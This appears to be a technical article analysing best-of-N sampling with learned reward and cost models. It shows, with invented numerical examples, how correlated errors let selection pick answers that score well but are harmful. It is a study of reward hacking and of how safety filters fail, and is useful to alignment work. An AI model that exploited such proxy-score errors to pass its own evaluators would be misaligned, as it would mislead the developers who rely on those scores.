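# Selecting among many samples with learned reward and cost models: how the errors of both are exploited together

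## Choosing one answer from many with a reward model and a cost model

Best-of-N sampling is a method for improving a language model's output without retraining the model. A program samples N answers to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how helpful people would find an answer. Where harm also matters, developers add a cost model, which predicts how harmful an answer is, and select on both predictions. Because both predictions can be wrong, selection favours answers whose helpfulness is overestimated or whose harmfulness is underestimated. If the two models tend to err on the same answers, the selected answer can score well on both measures while being unhelpful and harmful.

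### Best-of-N

The candidates come from a fixed language model, called the reference model. For a prompt x, the procedure draws answers y₁, …, y_N independently from this model, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. The answers differ because the model picks each word at random from a probability distribution. With N = 1, the output is an ordinary answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with N as high as 512, and described it as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

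Part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require access to the model's weights. A company that rents a model through an API can still sample and rerank its answers. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the example of a carmaker that uses customer feedback to improve a third party's in-car assistant. Some recent theoretical work finds the method statistically suboptimal and open to reward hacking, meaning high predicted reward without real improvement. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in response that, under mild conditions and with a well-tuned number of samples N, it is optimal when judged by how often its output wins a pairwise comparison.

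### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

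The Bradley-Terry model turns such verdicts into numbers. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r̂. They then train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) over the labelled pairs. This loss falls as the model scores the preferred answer, y_w, further above the other, y_l.

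The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the preference data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This does not affect best-of-N on helpfulness alone, which depends only on how the answers to a prompt are ranked. It is a problem for harm, because a developer usually wants to know whether an answer is safe, not just whether it is safer than another.

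### A separate model for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method was designed for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model itself towards answers that a reward model scores highly, but selection methods have since borrowed the set-up. Crowdworkers first marked each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a full and well-organised reply ranks higher on helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Annotators also agreed with each other more often when the questions were separate, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65%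 when they gave one overall preference.

The reward model trains on the helpfulness rankings with the loss given above. The cost model ĉ trains on the harmfulness rankings, where y_w now stands for the more harmful answer, and its loss has two extra terms for the safety labels:

−log σ(ĉ(x, y_w) − ĉ(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · ĉ(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · ĉ(x, y_l)),

with s = +1 for a harmful answer and s = −1 for a harmless one. The extra terms push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. In effect they compare every answer with an imaginary one that sits exactly on the border of safety and has cost zero, and this makes zero a usable threshold.

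On test data balanced across three rounds of training, the reward model of Dai and colleagues ranked 73.95% of pairs correctly and the cost model 70.44%. Some of the misses are due to noisy labels, because the annotators often disagreed. The sign of the cost model's score correctly classified 85.83% of answers as safe or harmful. An error rate of about one in seven is high for a safety check, though it includes both safe answers classified as harmful and harmful answers classified as safe.

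Later work has criticized the mixed loss. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when both answers in a pair are harmless, the ranking term still trains the model to give one of them a higher cost. The rankings also outnumber the safety labels, since six answers to a prompt yield 15 pairs but only 6 labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) dropped the safety-label terms because, in their view, these artificially inflate and deflate costs. Without those terms, nothing in training fixes the zero point, so the developer has to find a threshold by other means.

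### Notation and signs

Let r(x, y) and c(x, y) be the true reward and true cost of answer y to prompt x, the values that a careful and fully informed judge would assign. An answer is truly safe if c ≤ 0. The learned models supply the proxy scores r̂ and ĉ, and each error is the proxy score minus the true value:

- reward error: e_r = r̂ − r
- cost error: e_c = ĉ − c

A positive reward error e_r or a negative cost error e_c makes an answer look better than it is. The dangerous answers have both, and if the errors tend to occur together in this way, e_r and e_c are negatively correlated. Comparisons don't determine the level of r̂, so e_r has a definite value only once r̂ and r share a zero point, such as the average over the reference model's answers to the prompt. Some papers score safety where this notation scores harm, which reverses the sign of e_c.

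### Two ways to use two scores

Filter-then-rank selection discards every answer whose cost score exceeds a threshold and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. The cost model acts as a safety filter, and an unsafe answer that passes it is a false acceptance. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a version of this rule that abstains when no answer passes. Research & Development World reports that Anthropic used a similar method for one of its published coding results, sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke visible regression tests, and choosing among the rest with an internal scoring model. That filter ran actual tests, so only the ranking step depended on a learned score.

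Weighted selection returns the answer with the highest r̂ − λĉ. The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much predicted helpfulness the developer will give up to reduce the cost score by one unit. The two rules can select different answers, as in this invented example with a filter threshold of 0 and λ = 1.

| Candidate | Reward score r̂ | Cost score ĉ | Filter | r̂ − λĉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 2.0 | rejected | 1.6 |
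| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | rejected | 2.5 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.2 | passes | 2.2 |
| D | 1.5 | −2.0 | passes | 3.5 |
| E | 0.5 | −2.5 | passes | 3.0 |

Reward alone would pick A. Filter-then-rank picks C, which has the highest reward score of the three answers that pass the filter, and weighted selection picks D. Weighted selection picks A for λ below 0.4, B between 0.4 and 0.6, D between 0.6 and 2, and E above 2, so no value of λ makes it agree with filter-then-rank on C. At λ = 0.5, it picks B, which the filter rejects.

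Errors therefore affect the two rules differently. The filter treats C's margin of 0.2 the same as D's margin of 2.0, so a cost error matters only if it moves an answer across the threshold. In weighted selection, any cost error changes the combined score. The error in that score is e_r − λe_c, so an overestimated reward and an underestimated cost add up.

### Where λ comes from

Developers often set λ by hand. When Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, the extreme weights sacrificed one aim to the other. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive λ from a safety budget. They start from a constrained problem over policies, a policy π being any rule that assigns probabilities to answers:

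maximise E[r̂] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ĉ] ≤ τ.

Here π_ref is the reference model, KL measures how far π has moved from it, β sets the penalty for moving, and τ is the highest average cost score the developer will accept.

Nobody can search over all policies directly. The Lagrangian method moves the constraint into the objective as a penalty with multiplier λ, and for any fixed λ the best policy then has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp((r̂ − λĉ)/β) and rescales the total to one. Substituting this policy back leaves a function of the single number λ, which is the dual problem:

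g(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp((r̂ − λĉ)/β) ] ] + λτ.

The λ that minimises g solves the original problem, provided that some policy keeps its average cost score strictly below τ. The slope of g at λ equals τ minus the average cost score under the reweighted policy, and raising λ never increases that average. If the average is already at or below τ when λ = 0, the minimising λ is 0. Otherwise, binary search can find it by raising λ when the average is above τ and lowering λ when it is below, which halves the remaining interval at each step.

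To estimate the averages, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 answers from the reference model for each of 2,000 calibration prompts and scored them all. Because prompts in use may differ from the calibration prompts, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set and kept the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values, which took about two minutes. For Llama-3.2-3B, λ rose steeply as the budget neared the limit of what the reference model could supply. A budget of −3 needed no penalty, while budgets of −4, −4.25 and −4.5 gave λ values of 0.605, 1.662 and 17.373. No λ could meet a budget of −5.

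Chittepu and colleagues say that the calibrated λ corresponds exactly to the constrained optimum for best-of-N. This slightly overstates the result, because the derivation is for the reweighted policy, which differs from best-of-N with a finite N. Still, in their sweep, the average cost score of best-of-20 fell just under each achievable budget that required a penalty.

A larger limitation is that the derivation uses the learned cost ĉ throughout, so the procedure calibrates λ against ĉ and not against true harm. Wachi and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish their own work. Since c = ĉ − e_c, a policy whose average learned cost equals the budget τ has an average true cost of τ − E[e_c]. If the cost model underestimates the harm of the selected answers by 0.5 on average, the average true cost exceeds the budget by 0.5. More calibration prompts would estimate λ more precisely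 but would not reduce this gap.

### How far selection moves from the reference model

The KL divergence compares the selected answers with the reference model's ordinary output. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its probability under the reference model, then average over the answers that selection returns. Zero means no change. For best-of-N,

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

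with natural logarithms. The bound is 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Stiennon and colleagues and many after them treated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is close to exact when each possible answer is so improbable that N draws almost never contain a repeat. It is far too high when answers recur: for a model with just two equally likely outputs the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

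The proof works for any scoring function, so the bound covers weighted selection. It also covers filter-then-rank if the procedure falls back on the best rejected answer when nothing passes. If the procedure abstains instead, the bound can fail, because the returned answers come only from the part of the distribution that passes the filter. This is true even at N = 1, where the formula gives zero.

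Raising N from 10 to 1,000 adds only about 4.5 to the KL bound. But KL is an average over answers, and selection can make a single answer up to N times as likely. With N = 1,000, an answer that the reference model gives once in ten thousand draws can be selected almost one time in ten.

The winner nearly always rates well by the score used to select it. Beirami and colleagues show that it outscores a fresh draw from the reference model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 91% for N = 10 and 99.9% for N = 1,000, and that it comes close to this limit when samples rarely repeat. Its true quality may not rise with its score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the winner's reward score kept rising with N while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Even a single unbiased score tends to be too high for the answer it selects, an effect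 decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

Selecting on two scores leaves more room for error than selecting on one. Candidate C won under the filter with a reward score of 2.0 and a cost score of −0.2. If its reward error is +1.2 and its cost error is −0.9, its true reward is 0.8 and its true cost is 0.7, so the procedure has returned an answer that is unsafe and not very helpful. An answer that both models judged correctly could also have these scores. What true reward and true cost should one expect a winning candidate to have, given its two proxy scores?

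## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. They were writing about business decisions, such as how to develop an oil field, but the result also applies to best-of-N with a single reward score, because that score is an imperfect estimate of an option's true value.

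### The theorem

Smith and Winkler consider N options with true values μ₁, …, μ_N, where an option's true value is what an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. A real analysis might cost $50,000 when a complete one would cost millions, and its estimates V₁, …, V_N contain errors. The theorem assumes the estimates are unbiased, meaning that if the analysts repeated their work many times on the same options, each V_i would average out to μ_i.

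Let w be the option with the highest estimate (the winner) and b the option with the highest true value. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first inequality holds because b is truly the best option, so μ_b is at least as large as μ_w. The second holds because w has the highest estimate, so V_w is at least as large as V_b. The true values are fixed, so b is the same option in every repetition, and V_b − μ_b averages zero over the errors. The winner's gap, V_w − μ_w, is never smaller than V_b − μ_b, so its average, the expected disappointment, cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this average is zero only if b wins every time, so it is positive if errors ever put another option first.

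This is consistent with unbiased estimates. The error of an option named in advance averages zero, but the winner is picked for its high estimate, and an option is more likely to win when its error is positive. The proof doesn't require the errors to be small, normally distributed or independent.

Statisticians reached the same result independently. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2005; journal version 2007) describes a hypothetical study of two ways of teaching mathematics. Each school district adopts whichever method scored better there, and the researchers want to predict the national average. If they average the winning scores, their prediction is too high.

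Calling a reward model "unbiased" here means assuming that, among answers of equal true reward, the reward error e_r averages zero. The average is over answers because the model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring an answer again does not average its error away. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers violates this assumption, and the winner's score can then be too high for a second reason. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case where a straight-line model is accurate on past data but the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing. The model's errors are largest where data are sparse, and optimizing leads to treatments in that region.

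### How large the gap is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all truly worth zero. Their estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The option with the highest estimate is worth zero, so the expected disappointment is the average of the highest of three draws, which is 0.85. For estimates with standard deviation σ, it is 0.85σ. The chosen option is overestimated unless all three draws are negative, which happens one time in eight.

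More options make it larger. The highest of N draws is below v only if all N are, which has probability Φ(v)^N, where Φ(v) is the chance that one standard normal draw falls below v. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw, and its average is

m_N = N ∫ v · Φ(v)^(N−1) · φ(v) dv,

where φ is the standard normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this integral and evaluates it numerically. The result is 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in N adds less than the one before.

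Theoretical papers often replace m_N with √(2 log N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses it as an upper bound in an analysis of best-of-N. The bound is loose at practical sample sizes. At N = 1,000 it gives 3.72, and at N = 4 it gives 1.67, but the true value at N = 4 is 1.03.

Options of equal true value are in a sense the worst case, since even perfect estimates would rank them equally. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values differ, at −Δ, 0 and Δ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures first published for this case, which were too low.

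| Separation Δ | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Best option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The effect therefore fades much more slowly than the original paper suggested. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) still reproduces the uncorrected table.

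The only explanation in the correction is "an error in the simulation model", but the old numbers closely match the average of V_w − μ_b, the middle term of the proof. That term compares the winner's estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the winner's own true value. At Δ = 1.0, the winner's estimate averages about 1.22 and the best option is worth 1.00, a gap of 0.22. But the best option wins only 73% of the time, so the chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average, and the disappointment is 0.54.

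### Disappointment is not harm

In that example, choosing the highest estimate yields an average true value of 0.68, which is less than the 1.22 the chooser expected but better than the zero that choosing at random would yield. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) likewise argues that the decisions may be sound, and that the mistake is using the winning estimates to forecast how well those decisions will turn out.

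In best-of-N the true rewards vary too, because the answers are random draws from the reference model. Suppose true rewards are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_r, and reward errors are independent of them and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_e. The scores then have standard deviation √(σ_r² + σ_e²), and the winner's score averages m_N times that. Only part of the variation in scores reflects real differences between answers. That part is

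k = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²),

and an answer with score r̂ has an expected true reward of k · r̂. The winner therefore keeps a share k of its score on average, and the remaining share, 1 − k, is disappointment. With σ_r = σ_e = 1, k is one half:

| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward | Average true reward with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
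| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Disappointment more than doubles between N = 10 and N = 1,000, from 1.09 to 2.29, but the true reward also more than doubles. Under these assumptions, a developer who responded to the widening gap by drawing fewer answers would get worse output, although the estimated reward would be closer to the true reward.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives and tests the same split for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang scored all of them on 600 held-out questions, picked the best using a small subset, and checked the choice on the rest. With 16 questions in the subset, the winner's real lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine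 settings and subsets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.064. It tended to overstate how much of the lead was real because a few rewrites were catastrophic, so the true effects were not normally distributed.

The formula also implies that if independent normal noise were the only problem, true reward would always rise with the proxy score, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In their experiments, true reward rose and then fell, so there must have been another problem.

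### Unequal noise favours the noisiest options

True reward can fall even without bias or an unusual error distribution if the reward model is more accurate on some answers than on others. The table above assumes equal accuracy on every answer, but in practice the model is probably less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data.

In an invented example, nine answers in ten are ordinary, with a true reward of 1 and a reward error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest are unusual, with a true reward of 0 and an error with a standard deviation of 1.5. All errors are normally distributed with mean zero. An ordinary answer almost never scores above 3, because that would take an error of four standard deviations. An unusual answer needs an error of only two standard deviations to score above 3, which happens about 2% of the time.

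With 10 answers, nine ordinary and one unusual, the unusual one wins about 13% of the time, and the winner's true reward averages 0.87. With 100 answers in the same proportions, an unusual answer wins about 51% of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.49. With 1,000, an unusual answer wins about 98% of the time, and the average falls to 0.02. An answer picked at random averages 0.90. The winning score among 1,000 answers averages about 3.8, and nearly all of it is error.

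When the model scores some answers less reliably than others, selection does real harm, and the harm grows with N. High scores come mostly from the answers scored least reliably, so selecting for a high score ends up selecting for large errors. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that pulls noisier estimates further towards a prior average and can therefore change which option wins. If all options have the same noise and the same prior, the adjustment lowers the forecast but does not change the ranking.

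### Three related effects

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same object, say a drilling site, the one with the highest estimate tends to win and to overpay. A careful bidder considers what the object is worth given that everyone else estimated it lower. *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* explains that a bidder who skips this step should expect a loss that grows with the number of competitors. The mathematics resembles that of the optimizer's curse, but an auction has many estimators and one object, while best-of-N has one estimator and many objects. An auction winner also pays a price based on the estimate, so the error costs money. An inflated reward score does damage only if it changes which answer wins or if someone relies on it as a forecast. Many statisticians use "winner's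 curse" for both effects, as Hu and Tang do.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to overstate how extreme the underlying values are. It works in both directions, so the lowest-scoring answer is usually better than its score. It applies only when the true values come from a population with a mean, whereas the two-inequality proof holds for any fixed list of options. Best-of-N meets this condition, and in the normal model regression to the mean accounts for all of the disappointment. In that model, an answer's expected true reward depends on its score and not on how many answers it beat. With k at one half and an average reward of zero, a reward score of 2.0, such as candidate C had, implies an expected true reward of 1.0 whether N was 10 or 1,000. Drawing more answers matters because it makes a very high top score more likely.

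Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it.
- Extremal: selection reaches cases so unlike the usual ones that the proxy's relationship to the goal no longer holds.
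- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal, like a teacher who alters test scores.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, exploits the choice of proxy.

The optimizer's curse corresponds to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. In the simplest model of this form, the measure is the goal plus normal noise. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this form isn't really Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, and the tallest player will probably not be the best, but seven-foot players are still better on average than players who are six foot three. The measure is no worse at the top of the range than in the middle. The objection is right for equal normal noise, since every extra point of score in the table above brings the same half point of true reward.

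Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to the extremal form. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Noise alone can also do damage if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with such heavy-tailed errors, higher scores among the top scorers can go with lower true value.

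### Errors that all the options share

The examples so far assume that the options' errors are independent, but often they aren't. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same estimate of how much oil is there, a mistake in that estimate affects all the plans.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the expected disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the option with the overestimate is always chosen, so the disappointment is always the full fixed amount.

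Suppose N options have equal value and normal errors, and any two errors have the same positive correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part shared by all options, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part specific to that option. The shared part averages zero and shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which option wins or add to the average disappointment. The disappointment comes only from the individual part and falls to m_N · σ · √(1 − ρ). For N = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that is 1.09σ, compared with 1.54σ for independent errors. Likewise, if an error in how a reward model processes a prompt raises the scores of all answers by the same amount, it doesn't change which answer is chosen.

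A safety filter benefits less from this because it compares each answer with a fixed threshold, not with the other answers. If the cost model underestimates the cost of every answer to a prompt by 0.5, answers with true costs of up to 0.5 pass a filter set at zero, and drawing more answers doesn't help. A threshold can also produce disappointment when there is only one option. In Hu and Tang's example, a single candidate's true value is worse than the acceptance threshold by one standard deviation of the noise. The candidate is accepted about 16% of the time, and its error then averages 1.53 standard deviations in its favour. The same arithmetic applies to an unsafe answer whose true cost is one standard deviation above the filter's threshold.

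In these examples, the errors of different answers on one score are correlated. The reward error and the cost error of the same answer can also be correlated, and this correlation does not cancel when answers are compared, because each answer has its own pair of errors. It determines whether an answer selected because its reward was overestimated is also likely to have an underestimated cost.

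## What changes when reward and cost errors are correlated

For an unhelpful and unsafe answer to score well on both reward and cost, both models usually have to be wrong about it. Suppose their errors are normally distributed. If the errors are independent, about 1 answer in 1,900 has a reward error at least two standard deviations too high and a cost error at least two standard deviations too low. If the correlation ρ between them is −0.8, about 1 answer in 100 does, so a batch of 100 contains one on average. If ρ is +0.8, such answers almost never occur, because when an answer's helpfulness is overestimated, its harmfulness usually is too.

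ρ could be negative if, for example, a careful professional style raises the reward scores of dangerous answers and lowers their cost scores. The relevant correlation is across answers to the same prompt, which can differ from the correlation over a pool of many prompts.

The calculations for best-of-N below extend the normal model from one score to two. They are illustrations with invented numbers, not published results.

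### Weighted selection

The combined score used in weighted selection, S = r̂ − λĉ, splits into a true part and an error:

S = (r − λc) + (e_r − λe_c).

Let s_r and s_c be the standard deviations of the reward error and the cost error. The combined error has variance

s_r² + λ²s_c² − 2λρ·s_r·s_c.

A negative ρ makes the last term positive, which increases the variance of the combined error. With both standard deviations and λ equal to 1, the variance is 0.4 for ρ = +0.8, 2 for ρ = 0 and 3.6 for ρ = −0.8.

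How much of this error ends up in the winner? Assume that the true values and the errors are jointly normal with mean zero, and that the errors are independent of the true values. An answer's reward error then equals its combined score times Cov(e_r, S)/Var(S), plus a remainder that is independent of S. Selection depends only on S, so the remainder averages zero for the winner. The winner's combined score averages m_N · sd(S), where m_N is again the average of the highest of N standard normal draws. Multiplying the two gives

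winner's average reward error = m_N · Cov(e_r, S) / sd(S).

The same formula gives the winner's average cost error, true reward and true cost, with the matching covariance in each case. If σ_r and σ_c are the standard deviations of true reward and true cost, and ρ_t is the correlation between them, the covariances are:

- reward error: s_r² − λρ·s_r·s_c
- cost error: ρ·s_r·s_c − λs_c²
- true reward: σ_r² − λρ_t·σ_r·σ_c
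- true cost: ρ_t·σ_r·σ_c − λσ_c²

When N = 100, m_N is 2.51. If λ and all four standard deviations are 1, and true reward and true cost are independent, the winner compares with an average answer as follows.

| Error correlation ρ | True reward | Reward error | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 1.62 | 0.32 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| −0.8 | 1.06 | 1.91 | 2.97 |

The figures for cost are the same with the sign reversed. From the top row to the bottom row, the true gain falls by about a third and the error grows sixfold. The selected answer's score is highest in the bottom row, where the answer is worst. A developer who compared pairs of reward and cost models by the scores of their selected answers would therefore choose the pair whose errors do the most harm.

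### When helpful answers also tend to be harmful

True helpfulness and true harm are often related. Across possible answers to a prompt like "How to become a serial killer", true reward and true cost rise together.

Suppose true reward and true cost have a correlation ρ_t of +0.8. Few answers are then both very helpful and very safe, so even with perfect reward and cost models, the best of 100 answers would be only 0.79 better than average on each measure, compared with 1.77 if the two were independent.

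When errors with ρ = −0.8 are added, the true part of S has variance 0.4 and the error has variance 3.6, so S has a standard deviation of 2. The winner appears 2.51 better than average on each score but is really only 0.25 better, so nine tenths of its apparent advantage is error.

This cannot be detected from the scores alone. The covariance between r̂ and ĉ is the sum of the true covariance and the error covariance, which here is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and each score has variance 2. The covariance and variances are the same when the true values are independent and the errors are independent. Since a joint normal distribution depends only on means, variances and covariances, the two cases produce exactly the same distribution of scores, although the winner is 1.25 better than average in one and 0.25 better in the other. Distinguishing them requires outside information about the true values of some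 answers, however many answers are scored.

The same problem affects the choice of λ. Chittepu and colleagues treat the reward and cost models as fixed and calibrate λ from the models' scores, so their procedure would give the same λ in both situations. In the hard case, with ρ_t = +0.8 and ρ = −0.8, the winner among 100 answers compares with the average answer as follows.

| λ | Reward score | True reward | Cost score | True cost |
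|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.17 | +0.95 | −1.59 | +0.48 |
| 1 | +2.51 | +0.25 | −2.51 | −0.25 |
| 2 | +1.59 | −0.48 | −3.17 | −0.95 |

At λ = 0.5, the winner looks much safer than average but is more harmful. This happens for any λ below 0.8, and the effect grows as more answers are drawn. If true values and errors were all independent, the winner's scores at λ = 0.5 would be the same, but its true cost would be 0.79 below average. At λ = 2, the winner instead looks more helpful than average but is less helpful.

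In every row, the combined true value, r − λc, is still above average. This always holds in the normal model, because the covariance of r − λc with S equals the variance of r − λc, which cannot be negative. But weighted selection can raise the combined value while making answers more harmful, and a developer who sees only the scores would not know.

### Filter-then-rank selection

A filter is meant to rule out that trade by limiting the cost score. How harmful should we expect an accepted answer to be, given both its scores?

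With normal variables, the expected true cost is a weighted sum of the two scores. In the hard case the scores are uncorrelated and each has variance 2, so each weight is the score's covariance with true cost divided by 2. That covariance is 0.8 for the reward score and 1 for the cost score, which gives

expected true cost = 0.4 × reward score + 0.5 × cost score.

At any given cost score, a higher reward score means more expected harm, for two reasons. The answer may really be more helpful, and in this example helpful answers tend to be harmful. Or the reward model may have overestimated its helpfulness, in which case the cost model has probably underestimated its harmfulness.

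Suppose an answer is unsafe when its true cost is above zero, and that half of the reference model's answers to this prompt are unsafe. Among answers with a cost score of −1, the expected true cost is above zero when the reward score exceeds 1.25. About 19% of answers score that high on reward, and ranking favours them. True cost varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.42, so an answer with a cost score of −1 has a 12% probability of being unsafe if its reward score is 0, 50% if it is 1.25 and 95% if it is 3.

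Candidate C from the earlier example won under the filter with a reward score of 2.0 and a cost score of −0.2. If errors and true values are all independent, its expected true reward is 1.0 and its expected true cost is −0.1, which is just within the safe range. In the hard case, its expected true reward is similar, at 0.92, but its expected true cost is 0.7 and it has about a 95% chance of being unsafe.

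Suppose the filter accepts answers with a cost score of zero or less, which are half of all answers. The next table leaves out batches in which no answer passes. These make up half of all batches at N = 1 and about one in a thousand at N = 10.

| N | Winner's average reward score | Average true cost, hard case | Winner unsafe, hard case | Winner unsafe, all independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.56 | 25% | 25% |
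| 10 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 55% | 25% |
| 100 | 3.18 | 0.71 | 86% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 4.29 | 1.15 | 96% | 25% |

The filter is equally accurate throughout, and one in four accepted answers is unsafe. In the hard case, ranking by reward disproportionately selects answers from that unsafe quarter. The selected answer's cost score averages −1.13 at every N, so a developer monitoring cost scores would see no deterioration. True reward rises with N, from −0.45 to 1.70, so users would get answers that are both more helpful and more harmful.

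### When the reward score gives no information about harm

In the independent case, the reward score has no bearing on safety once the cost score is known. The general rule, with all four standard deviations equal to 1, is that the reward score's weight in the expected true cost is

(ρ_t − ρ) / (4 − (ρ_t + ρ)²).

| True correlation ρ_t | Error correlation ρ | Expected true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50ĉ |
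| 0 | −0.8 | 0.24r̂ + 0.60ĉ |
| +0.8 | 0 | 0.24r̂ + 0.40ĉ |
| +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.40r̂ + 0.50ĉ |
| +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.50ĉ |

High reward scores become a sign of hidden harm if helpfulness and harm tend to go together, or if the errors of the reward and cost models are correlated. Each correlation has the same effect on the reward score's weight when the other is absent.

The weight is zero at any noise level when the true values are independent of each other and the errors are too. It is also zero in the last row, where a high reward score is evidence of greater true harm but also evidence that the cost model has overestimated the harm. These two effects cancel exactly only because both models are equally noisy relative to the true values, so a developer could hardly rely on the cancellation.

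Where the weight is zero, the reward score still overestimates the selected sample's helpfulness because of the optimizer's curse, but a high score no longer makes the sample more likely to be unsafe.

Making the reward model more accurate does not solve the problem. Suppose the reward model is perfect, the cost model is as noisy as before, and ρ_t is +0.8. The expected true cost is then 0.59r + 0.26ĉ. For answers with a cost score of −1, the expected true cost rises above zero at a reward of only 0.45. A perfect reward model gives the highest scores to the most helpful answers, which on this prompt are mostly harmful. When one of them gets a low cost score, that score is most likely an error. A perfect cost model would solve the problem because the filter would then leave only safe answers to rank.

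A developer who knew the correlations could also use these formulas to correct the scores before selection. Estimating the correlations requires trustworthy judgements of true reward and true cost for at least a sample of answers.

### False feasibility and false ranking

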